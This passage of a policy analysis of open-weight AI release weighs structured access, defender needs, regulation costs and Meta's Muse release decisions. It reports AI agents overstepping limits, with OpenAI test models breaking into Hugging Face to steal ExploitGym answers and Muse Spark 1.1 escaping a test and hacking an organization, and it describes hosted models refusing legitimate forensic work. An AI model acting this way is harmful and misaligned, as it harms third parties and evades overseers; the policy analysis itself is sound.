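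The main objection to structured access is that developers choose who gets it. A company can pick a friendly auditor, or give researchers the access to study harmless questions but not awkward ones. Seger and colleagues take this objection seriously and describe the problem as "independence by permissions", in which academics do honest research but the company's permissions determine what they can study. Researchers may not know what to ask for, because the company knows much more about the model.

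Researchers can also lose access to a model. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the US government used export controls in June to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A researcher studying either model would have had to stop, even if Anthropic wanted the study to continue. Lee and colleagues found that people on r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum about running open models, often choose these models for reliability and to avoid disruption when a platform changes. The forum's users are mostly hobbyists and practitioners, but a researcher who needs to repeat an experiment has even more reason to worry about such disruption.

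Seger and colleagues suggest that a body with several kinds of members, or a government, could decide which researchers get access and how much. They also want governments to consider mandatory audits, reported to the public or an official overseer. These measures would answer much of the objection about friendly auditors, but they would make for a heavier framework, most of which doesn't exist yet. A defender of open weights can fairly say that published weights give researchers independence now, whereas good structured access is mostly a proposal. A critic can reply that an open-weight developer could offer structured access before publishing the weights, so the public wouldn't have to choose between the two.

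### Hugging Face's response to an AI attack

A recent example of the argument about defenders comes from Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent that got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters. The company wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions.

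Hugging Face first tried leading models through commercial interfaces, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it says such work usually takes. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

Hugging Face didn't name the models that had refused, and didn't know whose agent had attacked it. Both facts came out later in July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models did some of the work but refused a large part of it. OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack had come from its own models, which it had been testing with reduced refusals. The models were trying to steal the answers to ExploitGym, a test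 of hacking ability.

The account seems reliable, although Hugging Face has a business interest in open models. OpenAI, which had little reason to help the company make its point, confirmed that Hugging Face was already using open models for containment and forensic work when the two teams made contact. The refusals by Anthropic's models are also plausible given SaferAI's experience with Opus 4.7.

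Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that "open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." The company was more careful in its own disclosure, writing that the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to find and vet, before an attack, a capable model they can run themselves.

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI and crypto czar, said instead that American companies shouldn't restrict their models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Companies could do this by loosening safeguards on closed models, without publishing weights. OpenAI offered a narrower remedy by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access program, which gives vetted defenders more freedom to use its models for security work. If Hugging Face had joined such a program before July, it might have been able to analyze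 the log with a closed model. But it would still have had to send the attack data and stolen credentials to another company and trust that the provider wouldn't suspend its account during an emergency.

The incident is good evidence that defenders need some capable model under their own control, but much weaker evidence that they need the weights of the best hacking model available. Hugging Face needed a model that could read malicious code and explain a long series of events without refusing, and GLM-5.2 was good enough even though the best closed models were months ahead of it. Nobody can take GLM-5.2 away from defenders now, so a developer that withheld a stronger model would still leave them with the tool that worked in July, though it might not be enough against future attackers.

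The weak safeguards that made GLM-5.2 useful also make it risky, because a careful attacker can get the same help as an incident responder. A closed provider can at least try to tell the two apart by checking users' identities.

### Defensive work with closed models

Closed models have also been used for a lot of defensive work. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview was part of Project Glasswing, a program for selected organizations to secure their software before attackers had a comparable model. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that had only been reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a confirmed fix.

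In October, developers of the programming language PHP, which runs an estimated 70% of websites, shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws leaked early. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) described successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers by October 26, but no mass exploitation.

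These cases contradict the broad claim that defenders need open models. PHP's source code is public, so the researchers could audit it with any model, including a closed one. The traditional advantages of open-source software don't depend on whether the model reading the code is also open.

Project Glasswing also shows that defenders can find flaws much faster than maintainers fix them. Publishing the weights of a strong hacking model would let more defenders search for flaws, but it would also let attackers search while thousands of known flaws had no confirmed fix. However, open models could also help maintainers write patches cheaply. A developer that cites security benefits should estimate how many flaws people will fix with its model, since finding flaws doesn't protect anyone by itself.

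Closed programs also have a serious weakness, because the provider has to pick the right defenders in advance. Hugging Face is a well-known company and an obvious target, yet OpenAI brought it into the trusted access program only after the attack. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software is less likely to be chosen. Open models are available to all of them, provided they can find the hardware and someone who knows how to use it.

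Together, these cases support a policy of publishing models that are good at reading code and analyzing attacks, while giving models that are better at building exploits to selected defenders first. But one model often has both abilities, and further training can strengthen its ability to build exploits. A framework that used this policy would need to test how much exploit-building ability an attacker could get from the published version, and to set a date or condition for widening access.

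### Tying release decisions to outside findings

None of this makes a light framework constrain its developer. Tse and colleagues describe the benefits of openness at length, but say that those benefits alone don't determine whether a particular model's weights should be published. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would interest safety researchers at least as much as a harmless one.

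Outside scrutiny would answer the charge that light frameworks don't constrain developers if a framework required the developer to act on what outsiders found. Meta's framework doesn't require this, and an outside finding matters only if the Meta executive who decides on the release accepts it. The preparedness reports that Meta now promises could still help. If Meta reports that a model resists retraining and then publishes the weights, outsiders can test the claim and embarrass Meta if it is false. That would give Meta a reason to be more careful with its next model, but Meta couldn't retrieve the one it had published.

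A small change in wording would do more, by letting outside research on one release directly constrain the next. Meta's framework already covers any model at least as advanced as one Meta has found dangerous. Meta could also count models that a named outside body, such as AISI or CAISI, has found dangerous. It could also promise that if such a body finds a published Meta model dangerous, Meta will rate the successor High until testing shows otherwise.

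Outsiders would need access to a model before its weights are published to help stop the first dangerous release. A developer could let several independent teams retrain the model for two months, and promise not to publish the weights if any team made it reach a specified level of danger. Staged release could provide similar evidence. Seger and colleagues suggest that a developer that has to add many safeguards while a model is still behind an interface should expect misuse after open release, because people could then remove those safeguards.

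Testing before publication delays the benefits of openness, and the testers might leak the weights. When Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, the weights leaked onto the public internet about a week later. A research interface on the developer's own machines would reduce that risk, because the testers could retrain the model without holding a copy.

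## Spread of power and the burden of heavier rules

Since August 2026, Meta has publicly defended open models mainly as a way to spread power. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that the great danger is a few institutions controlling very capable AI, and that the remedy is to give the technology to everyone. Defenders of light frameworks often add that heavier rules would drive out open-weight developers and leave the market to closed companies. The two arguments are separate, because someone might think that published weights do little to spread power and still worry about what compliance costs a small developer.

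### What published weights transfer

People mean several things by power over AI, and publishing weights transfers only some of them.

| Power | Who has it with a closed model | What publishing the weights changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To use the model | The developer, which sets prices and can cut users off | Anyone can run it on suitable hardware, or pay any company that hosts it |
| To modify it | The developer, apart from limited fine-tuning by customers | Anyone can retrain it and change what it refuses |
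| To build the next one | Companies with enough chips, data and specialists | Very little |
| To set the rules | The developer, within the law | The developer can't enforce its rules on copies, but outsiders get no say in what it builds or releases next |

Kapoor and colleagues make a good case for letting people modify models. They think deciding what behavior is acceptable is too consequential to leave to one company, as happens with a closed model, because models now stand between people and information much as social media platforms do. Anyone who builds on an open model can set different limits. They also expect customized models to vary more in their behavior, so fewer applications would fail in the same way at once. This is compatible with Tse and colleagues' worry about shared flaws, since retrained copies can behave quite differently and still have a flaw from the original training.

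Access to a model matters most when somebody might take it away. Export controls kept Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and no government could have done that to a model people had already downloaded. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, applies this argument to activists who oppose authoritarian governments.

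But those governments can download the model too. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February after a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A developer that has published its weights can't refuse such uses. Open release therefore makes both activists and the state watching them less dependent on a company.

How many people gain this power depends on the hardware a model needs. Meta's Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and runs on a computer with one consumer graphics card, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Even if someone compressed it to four bits per parameter, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer, it would need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory. Most people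 will use a model that size through a hosting company. They still gain something, because they can switch hosts without changing models.

Published weights do much less for people who want to build a new model. The insurer Armilla AI notes in a blog post, *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, that open weights decentralize the operation of models but not necessarily their development. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that renting the chips to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million, and leading models now take far more computing. Weights are also a poor guide to making another model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

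Publishing weights also does not give the public a vote on what a developer does next. Seger and colleagues propose a mixed body to control access, which would spread that power without the developer publishing anything.

### The objection from concentration

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known objection to the power argument in 2023, which is that open models can leave computing power, data and distribution with the same large firms. A startup that builds on a free model still rents chips from a big cloud company and often reaches its customers through a big platform. Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, returned to the subject in an interview for the AI Now Institute (2026). Kapoor and colleagues accept part of the objection. They expect open models to increase competition among the applications built on them, but think the models are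 unlikely to reduce concentration in computing and specialized hardware.

The spread of Chinese models is the strongest reply. Nathan Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases, in *Open Language Models* (2026), has ten entries from January 2025 to August 2026. Nine come from Chinese developers, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss. Companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 appeared in July, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In the ranking of general ability that Mozilla used on September 1, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the leader, at 60% of the price.

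This is real evidence about distribution. Moonshot AI doesn't have the cloud business of Microsoft or Google, but it can reach users far beyond its own data centers by giving away Kimi K3. The evidence about building models is weaker. These companies trained their own models with their own chips and staff, so their success doesn't show that downloading weights turns anyone into a developer. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, is also a very large company.

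The market is still concentrated. Three providers account for about 88% of the AI that American enterprises use through APIs in production, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, an American company that has signed a public letter in defense of open weights, so he has an interest in making closed providers look dominant. The figure also leaves out companies that run a downloaded model on their own machines. Even so, it suggests that open models have not yet broken up the market.

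If Chinese models such as Qwen, Kimi and GLM already give users a capable model that no provider can take away, another open release from Meta adds little to users' independence. Zuckerberg argues that American open models should lead because they carry democratic values and strengthen the United States against its rivals. That may be a good reason for Meta to publish models, but it is about which country gains influence and doesn't depend on power being widely spread.

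Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, warned of "full AI communism" if open-weight models came to dominate, and called such models "inherently decelerationist". In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert takes the second remark to be about the economics of the AI buildout. If anyone can host a nearly equivalent model, the price falls toward the cost of running it, and the developer recovers less of what it spent on training. Lambert also warns that many of the people shaping this debate have reason to play down the best open models, and Ball's employer sells closed ones. However, open models could both make access cheaper and slow progress at the frontier, and people who want slower progress may not see the slowdown as an objection.

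### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Zuckerberg set out his argument on August 10, 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had an AI lawyer better than any human, he argues, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would work better than they do now. He thinks the same is true of cybersecurity, because a single holder of superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, whereas universal access would lead people to strengthen every system. In his view, it is most dangerous for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

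The example is persuasive about lawsuits because each side can use its lawyer to block the other's, but biology may be different. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that capable models could let people quickly weaponize a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while defending against one takes years even in the best case. An attacker who needs only a few weeks has an advantage over a defender who needs a vaccine program, even if their models are equally good.

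Zuckerberg is fairly relaxed about biological risks. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a serious problem. He would put most of the effort into controlling physical materials and speeding up cures, and he says that if harmful examples appear, "we should adjust our strategy". A company could do that with a hosted model, but once Meta has published a model's weights, it can adjust only its next release.

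His balance also depends on computing power, which open weights don't spread. He accepts that a self-improving AI running on a fraction of the world's computers could become more powerful than everyone else combined. To prevent this, he wants Meta, the other leading developers and cloud companies to build enormous computing capacity and commit most of it to goals that ordinary people choose. The public would then rely on a handful of companies to keep that promise, which is the concentration that Widder, Whittaker and West describe.

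Much of what Zuckerberg wants to distribute isn't open. He mostly describes personal agents that Meta would run for billions of people, free or at a low price, with an auction for extra computing. He promises a private mode that even Meta can't see into, but users still couldn't retrain a hosted agent or keep it if Meta withdrew it. His only commitment on open models is to resume releasing some of them. By PPC Land's count, he uses the phrase "balance of power" 23 times and never mentions advertising, Meta's main business.

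In the part of the essay most relevant to Meta's framework, Zuckerberg writes that nobody, himself included, should be the sole decision-maker, and that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. That would address the Future of Life Institute's complaint that the board had no power over deployment. The change constrains Zuckerberg less than it seems to, because he controls the company and can presumably replace directors who get in his way. It also leaves open how strict the criteria will be. Still, an executive who wants to release a model rated High would have to persuade somebody other than a colleague. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company, so the directors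 may soon have real cases to consider.

Zuckerberg also thinks delaying American releases by even a month could threaten the country's lead. He would give the government unfinished versions of new models so its engineers could fix weak systems before the models are released. But he concedes that taking longer to reduce new risks may be safer when American companies are more than a few months ahead. A framework could adopt that principle, which also follows from the marginal-risk argument.

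### Amodei's case for caution

In a July 27 post for Anthropic, Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open models and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, since the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

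Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. This could happen whether or not anyone publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret. He would restrict sales of advanced chips to China and stop industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains a model on huge numbers of a rival's outputs.

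Open weights matter more to his second fear, which covers misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks and failures of alignment. To address it, he wants mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be fully exempt. The tests should show whether openness adds risk and whether a developer can reduce it. He thinks testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate on biology because a pandemic would threaten it too.

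David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, objects to the regulator this would need. Fortune (2026) reports that he called it "a DMV for AI", after the American driver licensing offices notorious for their queues. He expects models to be held up awaiting approval while China, which he says won't adopt the same constraints, moves ahead. Fortune counters in its headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Delays are still a reasonable worry if the government has few qualified testers, and Amodei partly concedes the point about China by making its participation a condition.

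Anthropic would gain from rules that slow down open rivals, and critics have accused it of wanting such rules. Amodei's proposal is written to apply to Anthropic too, but even neutral rules would probably block more open releases than closed ones, because open-weight developers have few lasting fixes for a model that fails a misuse test. This imbalance would come from a difference in risk, so it would remain even if testing were free.

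### The open letter of July 2026

Amodei was responding to *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on July 24 by 25 companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The arrival of Kimi K3 prompted the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). American officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models, and the signatories wanted the government not to restrict open-weight models.

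Some defenders of light safety frameworks argue that open weights let startups, universities and hospitals use advanced models without paying top prices for every task. Customers can also keep control of their data and avoid being locked into one provider. They argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but they don't think prohibition is the right response. They ask the government to provide more computing power for startups and researchers, along with shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as a normal technique, while accepting targeted legal action against unlawful copying.

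The letter doesn't mention developers' own safety frameworks. Its closest statement about thresholds is a line supporting protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Read strictly, that would mean waiting for somebody to get hurt before restricting a kind of model, which is a bad policy for something a developer can't withdraw. Read more loosely, a convincing test result could count as a demonstration, and Amodei might have endorsed that sentence. He agreed with much of the letter, but refused to accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

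Several of the letter's signers have a commercial interest in open models. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of AI through open models would sell more of Nvidia's chips. Microsoft rents out computing power, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that would like cheaper models. Many sellers of chips and cloud services signed the letter, which fits Widder, Whittaker and West's argument that openness doesn't threaten that part of the market.

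On the day the letter was published, Constantin (2026) observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the three biggest companies that hadn't signed, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown. Lichtenberg (2026) added that OpenAI and Anthropic had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models. But TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that OpenAI had signed by the next day, and Google signed the same weekend. By August 3, Microsoft listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic was the only leading developer that did not sign.

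The late signatures are only weak evidence against the claim that closed companies want the government to eliminate their open competitors, because the letter doesn't require companies that sign it to publish any models.

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a different letter on July 28 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Scott (2026) complains in Truthout that the industry's letters about openness and safety both leave corporate power unquestioned. The complaint is fair about the July 24 letter, whose signatories want more competition among AI companies but propose nothing that would give people outside the industry a say in what those companies do.

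### How heavier rules could favor closed companies

The entrenchment argument has three parts. The simplest is that compliance has fixed costs. Writing a framework, testing for dangerous capabilities and paying an auditor cost about as much for a small developer as for a large one. Testing may even cost an open-weight developer more if it includes worst-case retraining. OpenAI relied on its own training methods and experts when it retrained gpt-oss this way.

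Some rules would also require things that only a model's host can do. Kapoor and colleagues say that open developers would find it very hard, if not impossible, to take responsibility for downstream use. Their examples include strict readings of proposals to watermark AI outputs, because a user could avoid the watermark by changing the code.

The last part is liability. A developer that had to pay for any harm anyone caused with any modified copy of its model would be taking on a risk it couldn't measure or limit. A sensible company would then stop publishing weights, whatever its models could do.

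The second and third parts are good objections to particular rules, but neither applies to duties that a developer can carry out before it releases the weights. It can test a retrained version of the model, publish the results, and withhold the model if they are bad. A law could also make developers liable for skipping reasonable tests instead of for everything that strangers later do with the model. Amodei's proposal, the framework of Tse and colleagues, and most of what critics have asked of Meta involve duties of this kind.

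### Costs, thresholds and exemptions in existing law

Whether fixed costs entrench anyone depends on their size relative to the cost of training. A compliance cost of $10 million, an invented and probably high figure, would be ruinous for a developer spending $6 million on training, as in Kapoor and colleagues' estimate for Llama 2. It would add about 7% to the cost of training a model that needs 10^26 computing operations. With chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, that training takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million.

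California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at about that level. As enacted in 2025, its framework requirement covers only developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law doesn't exempt open models, but the framework requirement doesn't apply to a small open-weight company because of its size. Developers can meet the law's main duties, including the framework requirement and the reporting of serious incidents, without controlling copies of a model after release.

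The EU's rules cover smaller models. The AI Act exempts open models from some of the paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. On the same assumptions about chips, a model at that threshold costs about $14 million to train, so a $10 million bill would add roughly 70%, a real burden for a new company. The EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act partly addresses this by letting smaller companies use simplified procedures. European guidance also treats a company that heavily retrains someone else's model as the provider of the result, which shifts some of the responsibility to that company.

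European data-protection law is a useful precedent because economists have measured its effects. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) tracked the outside technology vendors used by more than 27,000 websites before and after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. A week after enforcement began, websites had cut their use of vendors by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors, so concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had faded, although it lasted among advertising vendors.

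This supports the entrenchment argument in a way its defenders rarely mention. The small vendors lost business because customers chose to drop them, and large, familiar suppliers may have looked safer. AI rules could have the same effect if hospitals and banks respond by buying from the best-known closed provider, even when an open model is legal. But the overall effect was moderate and mostly temporary. The law also covers small companies as well as large ones, so this is weaker evidence against a rule that exempts small developers.

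Exemptions for small companies leave a gap, because a small company can publish a dangerous model. Thresholds based on computing power can also miss dangerous models, because a company that learns from a stronger model needs much less computing power than one that starts from scratch. Meta, for example, trained Muse Glimmer partly on data from its larger Muse Spark models. It would be better to start with cheap tests of every new model that comes near the frontier, and require expensive ones only if the results are worrying. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, takes a similar position. It accepts that limits on access may favor large AI companies, and recommends regulating by capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than by openness alone.

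The government could also pay for the testing. AISI and CAISI already test open models after release and could offer to test them beforehand. The July letter called for public investment in shared evaluation tools, which would remove much of the fixed cost that makes heavier rules hard on small developers.

### Whether cost can excuse Meta

Meta is a large developer. PPC Land reports its advertising revenue as $59.36 billion in a single quarter, or about $650 million a day, so it passes California's annual revenue threshold in one day. It would earn enough to cover the hypothetical $10 million compliance bill in about 22 minutes. If heavier rules entrench large companies, Meta would be one of them, and it was among the companies that gained from the data-protection law.

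Meta's conduct in Europe also suggests that cost is not the main issue. In July 2025 the company refused to sign the EU's code of practice, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the AI Act. Mistral, a much smaller developer of open models, signed. Mistral still hasn't published a safety framework, so its signature doesn't prove that it committed to much, but it evidently didn't expect the code to put it out of business.

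Delay is a better excuse for a light safety framework than expense. Zuckerberg writes that even a two-month lead is extremely valuable because rivals copy innovations so quickly, and a long evaluation could use up most of that lead. But a closed competitor that runs the same tests loses the same time, so delay is an argument against a rule that singles out open models, or against heavier promises that Meta makes while its rivals don't.

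### Bans, duties and thresholds

The entrenchment argument is about rules that apply to a whole industry. If Meta adopted a lower threshold for itself, it would put no burden on Mistral or a startup, and if Meta withheld a model, smaller developers would have one less free model to compete with. Meta could reply that voluntary promises tend to become legal minimums, since California law now requires what some companies first did by choice. It could address that risk by writing its framework for companies of its own size and saying so.

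Fixed costs don't justify high thresholds either, because testing a model costs about the same whether the developer would withhold it at 10 points of uplift or at 30. A developer that can't afford the tests has a case for help or for an exemption while its models are weak. If it is close to the frontier and can't afford them, it is publishing models without knowing what they can do.

The power argument supports high thresholds slightly more, because independence from a few providers is a benefit, and a developer that weighs benefits should accept some added risk to get it. But a more dangerous model usually also spreads more power, so the argument alone sets no limit on how dangerous a released model can be. Zuckerberg's version could set one if Meta asked, for each kind of harm, whether equal access lets people keep one another in check. Meta might then accept considerable hacking ability,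 if defenders could use it to fix systems fast enough, but very little ability to help make a pandemic virus. Its framework already lists cyber and biological threats separately, but it applies the same general standard, "substantially contribute", to both.

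## Release decisions made under the frameworks

On October 15, 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open. Three months earlier, it had rated the previous version, Muse Spark 1.1, High for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and it couldn't rule out the same rating for hacking. Under its April 2026 framework, Meta can release such a model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. People can usually train safeguards out of published weights, so the framework appears to have ruled out this release.

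A framework constrains a developer if the developer would have decided differently without it. Outsiders can rarely observe this directly. A company might keep a model closed because it is dangerous or because it wants to sell access, and it might open a model because the model is too weak to matter. Meta made four relevant decisions about its Muse models in 2026:

| Model | Meta's risk assessment | Release |
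| --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark | High in chemistry and biology before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Closed, April |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | The same, and High not ruled out in hacking before safeguards | Closed, July |
| Muse Glimmer | Outside the framework, but moderate or lower | Open, August 10 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Met the framework's thresholds for release | Closed, August 5; open, October 15 |

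### Keeping Muse Spark closed

Meta released Muse Spark in April as the model behind its Meta AI assistant. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the company couldn't rule out that the unprotected model would contribute materially to one of the framework's chemical or biological scenarios, so it rated that risk High. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added ways to detect and deter persistent misuse, and began monitoring users' long-term behavior for signs of an attacker. With these safeguards in place, it rated the remaining risk moderate or lower.

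Meta did roughly what it had promised, and in some ways more. The deployed system scored 98% on BioTIER, the refusal test for which the framework's illustrative standard is 80%. GPT-5.4 scored 75% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59%. Meta also tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on the difficulties that usually stop real attackers. One of the open models did better than Muse Spark on biological threats (56% against 50%) and equally well on carrying out an operation (92% each), though worse on chemical threats. Meta could have argued from these results that Muse Spark added very little and deserved a lower rating, but it still rated the model High.

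But the rating was a small burden for Meta, because Meta was releasing a hosted product and could run all of these safeguards itself. It would have been a large burden only if Meta had wanted to publish the weights, and there are reasons to doubt that it did. In July 2025, about eight months before Muse Spark came out, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source (Fortune, 2025). Meta also had technical advances to protect. Fortune (2026) reports that it had spent nine months rebuilding its AI systems and could now match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing.

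Meta's report also limits its conclusion to deployment in Meta AI. The framework would have required further tests, including training the model in the dangerous domain, if Meta had planned to publish the weights. Meta had probably chosen a closed release before it finished the risk assessment. If so, the High rating didn't determine that choice.

In an interview published in May, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, reportedly called Muse Spark unsuitable for open release. His opinion matters more than a spokesman's would because he is one of the executives who can approve releases under the framework. But he could have said this whether safety was the reason for the decision or a convenient justification for it. A dated record of the options Meta considered would be much better evidence. If it showed that Meta was planning an open release until the biology results came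 in, then the framework probably stopped the release.

Muse Spark scored close to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, so weak capability in that area doesn't explain the decision. It was clearly behind in hacking, where it solved 65% of the Cybench exercises, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* confirms that the model couldn't complete full attack scenarios. If it had been as weak in biology as in hacking, the framework would have allowed Meta to publish it.

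Meta published version 2 of its framework on April 7 and announced Muse Spark the next day, so it was probably finishing the rules while it tested the first model they would apply to. Muse Spark scored 47.7% on a test of misaligned behavior by AI agents, just under the framework's illustrative limit of 50% for a test of this kind, whereas GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta may have had good reasons for choosing 50%, but a limit does little to constrain a developer that may already have known the score when it set the limit.

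### Muse Glimmer and the framework's scope

Meta says in its model card, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, that the small model Muse Glimmer doesn't count as frontier AI under the framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence". It tested Glimmer in chemistry and biology, and inferred its ratings for hacking and loss of control from those of the original Muse Spark.

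Meta published Glimmer's scores beside those of Kimi K3, the much larger open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Adding the April scores for Muse Spark gives a useful comparison:

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 54.4% | 41.5% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 55.7% | 52.3% | 59.6% |
| Virology (VCT) | 49.7% | 37.0% | 48.0% |
| Biology knowledge (WMDP) | 88.4% | 86.5% | 89.1% |
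| Chemistry knowledge (WMDP) | 85.6% | 75.2% | 84.2% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 87.3% | 80.2% | 81.9% |

Glimmer scores below both other models on every test. Meta argues that a model weaker than existing open ones is unlikely to enable new threats. This marginal-risk reasoning is fairly convincing here because Meta named the alternatives and published the numbers.

The inferred ratings are a bit less certain. If Muse Spark couldn't carry out a full attack, a weaker model probably can't either. But outsiders can retrain Glimmer, whereas they couldn't retrain Muse Spark, and the card has no results for a version that Meta trained to be dangerous. The loss-of-control rating also depends partly on how a model tends to behave, and a less capable model isn't necessarily better behaved.

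Still, the model's weak capabilities are enough to explain this release. Most heavier frameworks would probably have allowed it too, so the release can't show whether Meta's framework constrains anything.

More troublingly, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has about the same knowledge of biology as Muse Spark, a model Meta rated High. Each model did better on three of the six tests. The scores come from separate rounds of testing, and Meta also based its rating on tests that aren't in the table. Kimi K3 therefore wouldn't necessarily get the same rating, but it would at least be a strong candidate for it.

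### How Muse Spark 1.2 became open

On the day it released Glimmer, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Muse Spark 1.2 was five days old at the time. In a passage quoted in Willison's *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), Meta described it as a coding-focused update to Muse Spark 1.1 with much more training on coding tasks.

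Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) describes improved hacking as the model's main change in dangerous capability. Its score on Cybench was 93%, up from 65% for the original Muse Spark. It was still far behind the best models on harder tests such as ExploitGym, where it succeeded in 0.8% of attempts, compared with 14.8% for GPT-5.5. Meta brought the risk down to moderate with safeguards designed for an interface it controlled, including analysis of users' activity over time. Meta would lose those safeguards when it published the weights.

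Meta also should have become more cautious after August 5, when it disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet during a hacking evaluation and broken into another organization's systems. In a letter to Zuckerberg, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked, among other things, how Meta had authorized reduced guardrails for its tests. Meta's misconfigured test environment didn't make the model more capable, but the incident shows that a model with a very low score on a difficult exploit test can still break into a real organization. Anyone who downloads the weights of its successor can reduce the guardrails.

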